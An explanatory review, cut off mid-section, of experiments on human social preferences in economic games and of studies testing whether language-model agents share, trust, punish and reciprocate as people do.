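# Do language-model agents inherit the human social dispositions that institutions rely on?

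## Which human dispositions do institutions rely on?

An institution is a set of rules, formal or informal, together with the means by which people enforce them. Courts, markets, firms, tax systems and shared fisheries are all institutions. Experiments and field research show that many people repay kindness, resent unfair treatment, feel bad about cheating and will spend their own money to punish a cheat. Without these dispositions, a good many institutions would cost far more to run or would collapse. This complicates the textbook economic account, which describes institutions as schemes of incentives for people who care only about their own gain and follow a rule when a fine, a lawsuit or a lost job would outweigh the benefit of breaking it.

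Language-model agents now take part in some of the same dealings. These are language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, set up to take actions such as bidding, messaging or allocating money, usually for a person or firm. Whether human institutions can govern such agents depends partly on whether the agents share the dispositions that institutions rely on in people. A disposition here means a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, whatever its internal cause. An agent that reliably returns favours has a disposition to reciprocate, whether or not it feels grateful.

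### What formal sanctions leave undone

Economists call employment contracts incomplete because they cannot specify or verify every circumstance that matters. A contract can fix a nurse's wage, hours and duties, but it cannot list every occasion on which the nurse might notice that a patient looks worse, and no court could later verify what the nurse noticed. The threat of dismissal deters only the shirking that a manager can see, so employers also depend on reciprocity, the returning of help for help and harm for harm. When the economist Truman Bewley asked American managers why they had not cut pay during the recession of the early 1990s, many answered that a cut would damage morale. Reciprocity can also work against the employer. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) describes workers on piece rates who punish colleagues for breaking the group's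 own production quota, and strikers who shun strike-breakers.

Each user of a commons, such as a shared fishery or pasture, gains by taking more, but all of them lose if everyone does so. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which users had solved this problem themselves, without a state regulator and without dividing the resource into private property. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers drew lots each September for named fishing sites and then moved along one site each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. The system took almost no effort to police, because the fisher whose turn it was at a good site would be there to defend it. In the long-lived commons that Ostrom studied, the users or people answerable to them did the monitoring, and a first offence usually drew a small penalty. Such a penalty works mainly by shaming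 the offender, who learns that the neighbours have noticed, and by reassuring everyone else that they are not the only ones keeping the rules. That reassurance matters if the users are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do and less when others do not.

Judged by expected penalties, sanctions look weakest in the case of tax. Suppose a tax office audits 2 returns in 100 and charges a caught evader the unpaid tax plus an equal penalty. A self-employed plumber who hides income on which she owes 1,000 dollars keeps that money 98 times in 100 and pays a 1,000-dollar penalty on top of the tax the other two times, for an average gain of 960 dollars. A selfish plumber with an ordinary tolerance for risk would hide the income. Employers report wages to the tax office, which leaves employees little to hide and explains much of their honesty about wages, but many people also declare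 income that nobody else has reported. Shame needs a witness, so it cannot explain that honesty, but guilt about the breach itself can, and so can a sense of fairness towards the taxpayers who do pay.

### A fine that made parents later

If guilt and shame help enforce a norm, a formal penalty might displace them. The standard example is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which recorded late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The parents' contract set closing time at four o'clock and had no clause on lateness; when a parent was late, a teacher waited with the child. From the fifth week, six centres picked at random charged 10 shekels per child (a little under three dollars) for pick-ups ten or more minutes late. Late pick-ups at those six rose from an average of 8 per centre per week to about 16 during the fine, and stayed high,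 at about 19, after the centres dropped it. The four centres without a fine showed no such rise.

One explanation is that the fine changed which social norm applied. Before the fine, parents who came late felt guilty or ashamed about imposing on a generous teacher. The fine turned the extra half hour into something they could buy, and people don't feel guilty about buying things. This explains why lateness rose, but it doesn't easily explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, when the extra time should have become a favour again. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity".

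Their other explanation does not involve guilt. At first, parents did not know what the owner would do if they were late too often; she might expel the child. From the fine, they learned that she was lenient and that a few shekels was the worst they could expect. Selfish parents would then come later, and would keep coming late after the fine ended because they still knew she was lenient. Gneezy and Rustichini concede that their data cannot decide between the two explanations. For support, they cite another of their experiments, in which people answered 50 questions from an intelligence test for a flat fee. Those who were also promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those who were promised nothing extra. There was no hidden penalty to learn about, so that result favours the explanation that people came to see the task differently.

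In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), lateness rose again under the same fine at different centres, and rose further after the fine was removed. The increases were largest among families who had been late most often before. But other fines have worked as intended. A French city did not see the Haifa pattern when it charged late parents according to the delay and their income, explained that the charge reflected the trouble lateness caused staff, and kept exclusion as a last resort. People who answered online surveys based on the day-care story also said that a fine would make them more punctual. So a small fine can displace a norm, but no one has shown that fines generally do.

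### Four games and what people do in them

In field cases like these, self-interest is hard to separate from concern for others. The fishers of Alanya would keep meeting for decades, so even a selfish one had reason to cooperate. Laboratory games remove such reasons because players are anonymous, earn real money, and in many designs meet only once. Their choices are therefore evidence of social preferences, the weight a person gives to what others receive or intend.

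The dictator game is the simplest. One player gets a sum, say 100 points, and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. A selfish dictator would give nothing, but people give about 28 points on average. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses this figure as a human baseline for language models. The main meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many experiments, is *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011). Giving falls by about half when the procedure hides each choice from the experimenter as well as the recipient. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis and found that giving also falls when dictators may take money as well as give it.

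In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Henrich (2000) explains that if both players were selfish, a proposer dividing $20 in whole dollars would offer $1, and the responder would accept because $1 is better than nothing. People in industrial societies most often offer half. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) covers 75 results from 37 papers and reports that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Both figures fall as the sum grows. The average offer is only 28% in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much of an ultimatum offer is caution about being refused.

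The trust game imitates an unsecured investment. An investor sends part of a sum to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, commonly by three, and the trustee returns as much as he likes. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so a selfish investor who foresees this sends nothing. In the benchmarks that Bin Tareaf compiled, investors send about 50% of what they have and trustees return about 37% of what is available to them. With tripling, an investor who sends 50 of 100 points gets back 55 or 56, so trusting strangers roughly breaks even. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) covers 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and reports that people send different amounts when their counterpart is simulated. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier analysis of 84 experiments by Johnson and Mislin, attributes about 40% of the variation in trust to differences in experimental procedure.

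The public goods game has several players and is the nearest of the four to a commons. Each player gets an endowment and chooses how much to put into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally, including to those who gave nothing. Fehr and Gächter gave each of four players 20 points and paid every player 0.4 points for each point in the pool, so that

earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × everyone's contributions.

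If all four players contribute everything, the pool holds 80 points and each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player keeps her 20 while the others contribute theirs, she earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and each of the others earns 24. If all withhold, each earns 20. Each point a player contributes lowers her own earnings by 0.6 points, whatever the others do, and raises the group's total earnings by 0.6. Economists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

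Contributions in public goods experiments tend to fall over time. In 12 experiments that Fehr and Gächter cite, people contributed an average of 40 to 60% of their endowment in the early rounds, but 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the last round. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) attribute the decline to imperfect conditional cooperation, in which many people want to give slightly less than others do, rather than to players gradually learning that they earn more by withholding. Contributions can therefore fall without anyone becoming more selfish. If everyone gives nine-tenths of the group's average from the previous round, an average contribution of 10 points falls below 4 after nine rounds.

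### Putting a number on the dislike of unfairness

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how much a person prefers them, which covers several of these results at once. For a player who receives x while another receives y, it is

U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0).

The first term is the player's own money. The number a measures how much she dislikes being behind, and b how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b lies between 0 and 1 and is no larger than a, since few people dislike being ahead more than being behind. If a and b are both zero, she is the selfish player of the textbook. With more than two players, she compares herself with each of the others and averages the results.

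The function yields the smallest ultimatum offer that a responder will accept. Let the proposer offer s points out of 100, with s below 50. Accepting leaves the responder with s and behind by (100 − s) − s = 100 − 2s, so her utility is s − a(100 − 2s). Rejecting gives both players nothing, and a utility of 0. She accepts if

s − a(100 − 2s) ≥ 0, that is, if s ≥ 100a / (1 + 2a).

With a = 0, she accepts any offer. With a = 0.5 she accepts only offers of at least 25 points, and with a = 1 at least 33, a third of the total. The threshold rises with a but never passes 50. Because a single estimate of a predicts which offers she will accept and refuse, the function is useful for comparing people with machines.

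The function has known faults. Each point a dictator gives away leaves her with 1 less and narrows the gap by 2, so the function predicts that she gives half if b is above 0.5 and nothing if b is below it. Real dictators often give something in between. The function also depends only on who ends up with what, but people also care about intentions.

In the public goods game, Fehr and Schmidt's model implies that a single selfish member can end cooperation in a group of fair-minded people if they can discipline him only by ceasing to contribute themselves. Suppose first that the other three players all contribute everything. If the fourth player contributes too, everyone earns 32. If she withholds, she earns 44 but ends up 20 ahead of everyone else, for a utility of 44 − 20b, where b is her aversion to being ahead. She therefore contributes if b is at least 0.6. Now suppose one of the other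 three is certain to free-ride. If she contributes, she earns 24 and ends up 20 behind him, for a utility of 24 − 20a/3, where a is her aversion to being behind. If she withholds, she earns 36 and ends up 20 ahead of two players, for a utility of 36 − 40b/3. She contributes only if 2b − a is at least 1.8, but under the model's limits on a and b that quantity is always below 1, so she withholds.

### Paying to punish

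Fehr and Gächter let players punish each other. After seeing what each group member had contributed, a player could assign "points" to any of the others. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by a tenth. The punisher paid 1 token for one point, rising to 30 tokens for ten. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had tested costly punishment in 1992, but in their design the same people met for an unknown number of rounds, so punishing could pay off later. Fehr and Gächter removed that possibility as far as they could by announcing that each game would last ten rounds, hiding identities, and in some sessions reshuffling the groups every round. A selfish player should never punish under those conditions, so the option should have no effect, but it had a large one among the 112 students who took part.

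| Mean contribution out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round of the fixed groups, 82.5% of players contributed everything when others could punish them. When punishment was impossible, 53% of the same people contributed nothing. Contributions jumped in the first round in which punishment was possible, so players seem to have expected it. The further players fell short of what the rest of the group gave, the more others punished them. In the fixed groups, those who fell short by 14 tokens or more lost about two-thirds of their earnings for the round. Cooperators reported strong negative emotions towards free-riders, which grew with the size of the shortfall. Such anger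 makes the threat of punishment credible, because an angry person will punish even when it wastes money.

Fehr and Henrich use the term strong reciprocity for this readiness to repay gifts and punish norm-breakers, even among anonymous strangers. The two dispositions do not always occur together, although the single term suggests they do. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, sorted participants by whether they tended to match others' contributions or to free-ride, and found that the free-riders punished about as much as the matchers. A measurement of one disposition is therefore a poor guide to the other.

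Whom people punish also varies from place to place. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran public goods experiments with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. In some places players punished only low contributors. In others they punished high contributors just as much, and in some of these, punishing high contributors cancelled the gain that punishment otherwise brings. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* places university students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich among the groups that quickly came to cooperate, and students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens among those where many paid to penalise people more generous than themselves. The science journalist Begley reports in *Human nature the world over not so fast* that the most cooperative group put in 90% of its chips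 and the least cooperative 29%.

Weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law predicted antisocial punishment, so Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the opportunity to punish benefits a society only if it also has strong norms of cooperation. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* points out that this cross-country pattern is a correlation, and that antisocial punishment may cause low cooperation rather than result from it. The review *Punishment* reports a meta-analysis of 18 societies in which the threat of punishment raised cooperation more where trust was high, but it also reports signs that journals had favoured studies with positive results. The effect of punishment also depends on the rules of the game. In Southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common, Fatas and Mateu (2015) found in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* that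 it damaged cooperation in the ordinary public goods game, but that punishment still worked well when the lowest contribution in the group determined everyone's result.

Other games show similar variety. Henrich (2004) reports that behaviour in small-scale societies varies with how people deal with one another in daily life. An average offer of 40% therefore describes the people economists have mostly studied. An agent that departs from this average may still resemble some human population, and a claim that an agent matches humans has to specify which population it matches.

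### How a language-model agent is made

A language model starts as a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the function assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which is trained only to predict text. It can continue a complaint, a contract or a negotiation over a used car much as a human writer would. Its training text also includes papers and textbooks on the games described above. A base model that offers 40 points out of 100 may therefore be imitating how people bargain, or it may be reproducing a result from its training text, a problem researchers call contamination.

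In post-training, developers train the base model further on sample conversations, on the preferences of raters who compare its answers, and on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs. Some of this training produces reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Any of this training could change a disposition. Raters may favour considerate replies, while a reward for finishing a task is the same however little the model leaves for others.

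Finally, an operator, the person or firm that deploys the agent, writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation or task. In a public goods game, ordinary software sends the model the system prompt, the rules and the results so far. The model writes, say, "contribute 12", and the software calculates the earnings and adds them to the text for the next round. The model's parameters usually stay fixed throughout. That text contains all the agent's information about the other players' conduct. It also lists the agent's own earnings, which the agent will never spend.

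### Four tests of a disposition

If an agent matches the human average, that is weak evidence that an institution could rely on it. The human cases suggest four stricter requirements.

An institution can rely on a disposition only if it appears unprompted. Fehr and Gächter's instructions called the public good a "project" and never used the word "punishment", but people still punished each other. If an agent shares fairly only when its operator instructs it to in the system prompt, the institution is relying on the operator, and the operators with the most to gain from cheating are the least likely to give that instruction.

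Cooperation also has to respond to what others do. An agent that contributes 20 points every round, whatever the other players do, raises the group's average contribution but gives a free-rider no reason to stop. Commons and workplaces depend on people who will stop cooperating if others don't cooperate, so a test needs to vary the other players' contributions and check whether the agent's rise and fall with them.

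Institutions can't rely on a disposition that disappears when acting on it requires a sacrifice. In the games used to study people, the sacrifice is money the player would otherwise take home. For an agent, it is a lower number in a record, so we may learn little from the agent's generosity. A better test is whether the disposition holds when it conflicts with the goal the agent has been given, for instance when honest dealing would lose its operator a sale.

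The last requirement is that the disposition survive changes in wording and instructions. People do not fully meet it either, as the dictator game and perhaps the day-care fine show, so agents should be compared with people rather than with an ideal. Bin Tareaf distinguishes changes that present the same rules in another form, such as listing two actions in the opposite order, from changes to what the agents are told. An agent has no good reason to behave differently after the first kind of change, though it may after the second. Even a sensible shift can destroy trust, because the other parties to a bargain normally cannot read an agent's system prompt and so cannot tell whether an added sentence has turned a fair dealer into a ruthless one.

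## Do agents share, trust and refuse unfair offers as people do?

Soon after GPT-4 appeared, researchers tested language models in one-shot games, in which the players meet only once, and the models did not play like the selfish players in textbooks. *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023), which was later expanded to cover eight GPT, Llama and Mistral models, found that most of them gave weight to the other player's earnings and repaid kindness. Larger models were less selfish in the GPT and Mistral families but more selfish in the Llama family.

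In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in trust games between November 2023 and January 2024 and compared them with 82 women who had played similar games in a laboratory. In the one-shot game, the models trusted about as much as people did but differed more in how much they repaid. ChatGPT-4 both trusted and repaid more than people. However, each request had a model play 30 games against itself, so it chose both players' moves with its earlier games in view, which is quite different from two strangers playing once.

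Some newer models give away more than people do, others give away less, and many vary far less than people do. An average can hide all of these differences.

### Offers of more than half

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models as both proposer and responder in the ultimatum game, with $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 to divide. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. They asked each question at least 50 times, in a fresh conversation each time. As responder, a model named the lowest share it would accept instead of reacting to an actual offer.

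That lowest share gives a rough value for *a*, which measures the dislike of being behind in Fehr and Schmidt's function. A responder who refuses anything under *s* points out of 100 has *a* = *s* / (100 − 2*s*). In the table, B stands for billions of parameters.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
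| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

People offer about 40% on average. Araujo and Uhlig take 25% as a reasonable guess for the lowest offer a person will accept, which corresponds to an a of 0.5. Four of the six models would accept less than that, and GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer. When the responder is a person, the risk of refusal discourages low offers, but a proposer that knew it faced GPT-5 mini could keep nearly the whole sum.

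Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 gave away more than they kept. The models' explanations for such offers mostly described a large offer as the safe way to avoid refusal. That fits poorly with Llama 3.3, which offered about 92% when playing for itself against another AI for 10 dollars, but would have accepted about 2% as responder in the same situation. The wording of the question may also have contributed to the large offers. It gave the model 10 dollars "to distribute" between two players, but the answer form had one field for the amount to "keep" and another for the amount to "distribute". A model that read the second field as the sum to be divided would seem to give everything away. Araujo and Uhlig regard the large offers as genuine and suspect that training for helpfulness produced them.

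Like people, four of the six models offered a smaller share of larger sums, with the share falling 5 to 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Gemma's share rose, and GPT-5 mini's hardly changed. GPT-5 mini was the only commercial model, and the two models that offered more than half on average date from 2023 and 2024. The study is therefore better evidence that models can be excessively generous than that current leading models are.

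### Dividing one's own money and someone else's

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used a version of the dictator game in which the other player may refuse an offer, but the proposer then keeps the whole pot. This was meant to stop fear of refusal from influencing the models' offers. They tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, including Microsoft's Phi 4, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4. Most of the models often offered close to half, whereas people give about 28%. Gemma 3 offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered close to nothing.

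To check whether the models followed the rules, Cook and colleagues also ran a "pie game", in which the first player divides the pot into two shares and the second chooses which to take. Even a selfish first player should then divide the pot equally, and the eight models they tested did so to within a few points.

Cook and colleagues then estimated Fehr and Schmidt's two weights from the dictator offers. They report b, the dislike of being ahead, as a logarithm. Converted back, it ranges from about 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2, except for Maverick, at 0.17. For people, they cite a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, which on their reading puts both weights between 0.4 and 0.5. The direction of this difference is more certain than its size, because every b above 0.5 predicts the same equal split. The exact figure depends on how much randomness the estimate allows, since a strong preference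 with careless choices produces the same scatter as a weaker one with careful choices. Taken literally, a b above 1 describes someone who would throw away a dollar of her own just to reduce her lead, which is why Fehr and Schmidt excluded such values.

Several models were also less generous when advising a player than when playing for themselves. In Cook and colleagues' study, Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 44% of the pot as "Player A" but recommended offering about 1% when advising Player A. Llama 4 Scout's offers fell from 45% to about 1%, although OLMo 2 and Phi 4 changed little. Araujo and Uhlig saw the same pattern in four of their six models, most sharply in Llama 3.3, whose offers fell from about 92% when it played for itself to about 20% when it advised a person. An agent at work usually acts for an operator or a customer, so its offers as an adviser are the better guide to how it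 will treat other parties, and they suggest that several of these models are much less generous than their usual scores indicate.

Framing the task as something other than an allocation had a similar effect. In one version, a currency trader holds a position worth 100,000 dollars and may offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoffs match those of the dictator game, with the discount in place of the gift. Both Llama 4 models gave nothing, and other models made more selfish offers, to varying degrees.

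Cook and colleagues think this works partly because the model no longer recognises a famous experiment, and their transcripts give some support. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted", which is a finding about the ultimatum game and is irrelevant when the proposer loses nothing if the offer is refused. But a human trader would not give strangers a discount either, and nobody would call her unfair. The currency version changes both the norm that applies and how familiar the problem looks, so it cannot show whether the models' fairness is memorised or merely sensitive to context.

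### What models expect trustees to return

An investor in the trust game has to guess how much the trustee will send back. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) measured that expectation in 20 models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Grok-4.1-Fast and the Claude 3.5 series.

Yan and colleagues repeatedly fed each model's predictions back to it. The model first reads five past exchanges, in which investors sent 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 dollars and the trustees received three times as much, 75 dollars in all. It then predicts what fraction a new trustee will return. If it predicts 0.4, a program generates five new exchanges in which each of the 75 dollars has a 40% chance of being returned, and shows only those to the model in the next round. Five exchanges carry little information, so over 30 rounds the starting fraction stops affecting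 the predictions, which come to reflect the model's own expectation. The team ran 270 such chains for each model, with starting fractions from 0.1 to 0.9.

GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the 37% that human trustees return on average, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected less. This difference could matter in practice because trusting strangers barely breaks even at human rates of return, so a small drop in expected returns can remove the reason to invest. The expectations of some older models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, clustered around two separate values, as if there were two kinds of trustee. GPT-4.1's expectations also varied with the investor's identity, from about 30% to 45%, and describing the investor as kind raised them far more than describing the investor as competent.

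These figures are predictions about other players. The prompt asked the model to imagine being a behavioural economics researcher, and a model that had only read the published averages would do well. Yan and colleagues compared predictions with behaviour only for GPT-4.1, by asking it to play the trustee. Its choices correlated almost equally with its own predictions (0.823) and with the human distribution (0.817). If a model expects others to repay as people do, that is therefore weak evidence that it will do so itself.

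### Cooperation across 25 models

The studies so far mostly cover small or open models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers, ranging from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last three, from early 2026, are the newest models in any of these studies. Each model played 38 games without a system prompt, and the options had neutral labels such as J and F.

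Ten of the games count towards the cooperation rate, which is the share of rounds in which a model took the cooperative option. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, both players earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The other six are three public goods games, a commons game, a game about sharing a restaurant bill, and a game about going to a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than 60% of people go. What counts as cooperating in the bar game is debatable.

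The other indices are similarly simple. The coordination rate is the share of rounds in which the players' choices match, and the trust index scores investors' behaviour from 0 to 1. Strategic depth is based partly on a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the pick nearest two-thirds of the average wins. Affonso calculates the number of reasoning steps as log(guess/50) / log(2/3), so a guess of 22 counts as about two steps.

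The models scored similarly on coordination and strategic depth, with coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06 and 0.11. They differed more on cooperation, where the coefficient was about 0.5 and rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites a 37% cooperation rate for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, near the middle of the models' range. Trust scores ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. Cooperation and trust did not always go together. Llama 3.3, for example, cooperated in only 20% of rounds but scored 0.59 on trust.

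Cooperation rates differed partly because the models faced different opponents. Sixteen cheaper models played one another as well as fixed strategies such as "always defect", with five trials of each pairing. The nine most capable models played only fixed strategies, once each, and their opponents cooperated more. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. If its opponents had cooperated half the time, as those of the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 did, it would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds. The same calculation gives 37% for Haiku, so the gap between the two shrinks from 32 points to about 12. The correction is rough because some opponents were reacting to the model's own moves. GPT-5 Nano's score depended little on its opponents, because it cooperated only 2% of the time even after they had cooperated.

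Affonso names the developer as the best predictor of cooperation, ahead of a model's size, reasoning ability or generation, but supports this with descriptive summaries and no formal test. The cooperation rates of the four most capable Claude models are within 2.5 points of one another, but OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 54% and Google's from 8% to 57%. In Affonso's table, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variation in cooperation rates between models. With seven developers and only 25 models, randomly shuffled developer labels would account for 25% on average. A buyer who knows only which company made an agent therefore knows rather little about how much it will cooperate. Anthropic is an exception, though its cheaper models, which faced different opponents, scored 30 points lower.

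Most of these games last ten rounds, so a selfish player may have reason to cooperate early. The final round is closest to a one-shot test, because the prompt gives the number of rounds and nobody can retaliate afterwards.

| Cooperation rate (%) | First round | Ninth round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 56 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 61 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 47 | 1.5 |
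| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 54 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

People cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round of such games. Opus 4.6 is well above that range, and both Gemini models are below it, even though Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the earlier rounds. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that they may fail to reason back from the end of the game. Copying the opponent's last move would also produce much the same figures. The Gemini models' behavior is easier to interpret, because they cooperated while they could gain from it and then stopped, as textbook game theory predicts for a selfish player with a reputation to protect.

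### Averages that look human

Of Araujo and Uhlig's six models, Llama 3.3 had the average offer closest to the human average, at 44%. But it offered either nearly everything or almost nothing, depending on whom it was playing for, and hardly any of its individual offers were typical of a person.

Most models also give nearly the same answer each time they face the same situation. Araujo and Uhlig began with 100 repetitions of each question and cut them to 50 because the answers barely varied. The size of the sum and the identity of the players account for 94% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1's offers. Gemma 3's offers in the dictator game were so constant that Cook and colleagues could not estimate its preferences. People given identical instructions differ a great deal, and in the dictator game some give nothing while others give half.

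Institutions use that variety, since a few members who are willing to punish can discipline the rest. A hundred agents built on one model with the same instructions may lack it, since they will probably all act alike in a given situation. They can also all change at once when a firm replaces the model. In Affonso's data, GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50% of rounds and GPT-5 Mini in 6%, so a firm that replaced the first with the second would make all its agents much less cooperative.

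## Do agents reciprocate and forgive in repeated games?

An agent that cooperates with the same partner round after round may be doing so only to raise its own score. In the standard prisoner's dilemma from Affonso's study, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5. Suppose that another round follows with probability d and that the partner plays "grim trigger", cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for good.

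A selfish player who always cooperates earns 3 points a round. The game lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average, so she can expect 3/(1 − d) in total. If she defects at once, she earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), that is, if d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

When d is 0.9, for example, cooperating earns 30 points on average and defecting earns 14. A player with no concern for others will therefore cooperate throughout the game, and her record will look the same as a fair-minded player's.

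An experimenter can tell the two apart by changing how the partner plays, announcing which round is the last, or having the partner defect once and then cooperate again.

| Type of player | Partner turns to defection | Known last round with a cooperative partner | Partner defects once, then cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates from habit | Keeps cooperating | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Conditional cooperator | Stops | Cooperates | Soon resumes |
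| Selfish calculator | Stops | Defects | Resumes only if it pays |

As in Affonso's games, the last round is usually the clearest test. Earlier rounds are harder to interpret because selfish players may cooperate in them too. If two selfish players each know the other is selfish, they should defect in the last round. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the first round. But a selfish player who thinks her partner may reciprocate has good reason to cooperate until near the end.

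Forgiveness matters because deliveries arrive late and messages get lost, and few business relationships would survive if every accident ended cooperation for good.

### Early models: unforgiving, or too forgiving

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play games that the models were told would last ten rounds. When a partner defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game, GPT-4 never cooperated again. The paper was first released in May 2023, and the final version, published in 2025, added human players.

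GPT-4 may have kept defecting out of self-interest, since a partner who cooperates anyway is easy to exploit. But when the prompt added that the partner could make mistakes, GPT-4 was cooperating again by the third round. The partner was just as exploitable as before, so self-interest doesn't explain the change. GPT-4 seems to have treated a defection as deliberate unless the prompt suggested otherwise.

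In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 over 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated less than 40% of the time, but nearly always cooperated with those that did so more than about 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 still cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds with hostile opponents. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated, which resembles grim trigger.

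Fontana and colleagues also scored each model on five traits, three of which characterize the most successful strategies. A nice player is not the first to defect, a retaliatory one immediately answers an unprovoked defection, and a forgiving one returns to cooperation afterwards. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, has all three traits, but no model had all three in any condition.

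The study gives limited support for its title's claim that models are nicer than people. Fontana and colleagues did not test people themselves and relied on earlier experiments, in which people cooperated more when the game was likely to continue and the temptation to defect was small. The models in their study faced opponents that played at random, so cooperating could not make an opponent more likely to cooperate. The prompt told the models to collect as many points as possible, so some of the extra cooperation may reflect a failure to notice that the opponent was random.

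### Partners with reputations and faces

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated de Melo's earlier experiment with language models in place of people. Each game had 20 rounds. Players earned 5 points each if both cooperated and 3 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 2. To disguise the dilemma, the instructions described it as a choice between investing in a green project and a blue one.

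The partner was a computer script, either generous or extortionate. The generous script always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection. The extortionate script cooperated just often enough to keep the other player cooperating, while earning more points for itself. Before the game, the model read that a questionnaire had shown the partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about the partner. After each round, it also saw a picture of the partner's face. Some partners looked happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model, while others showed the reverse pattern or no expression.

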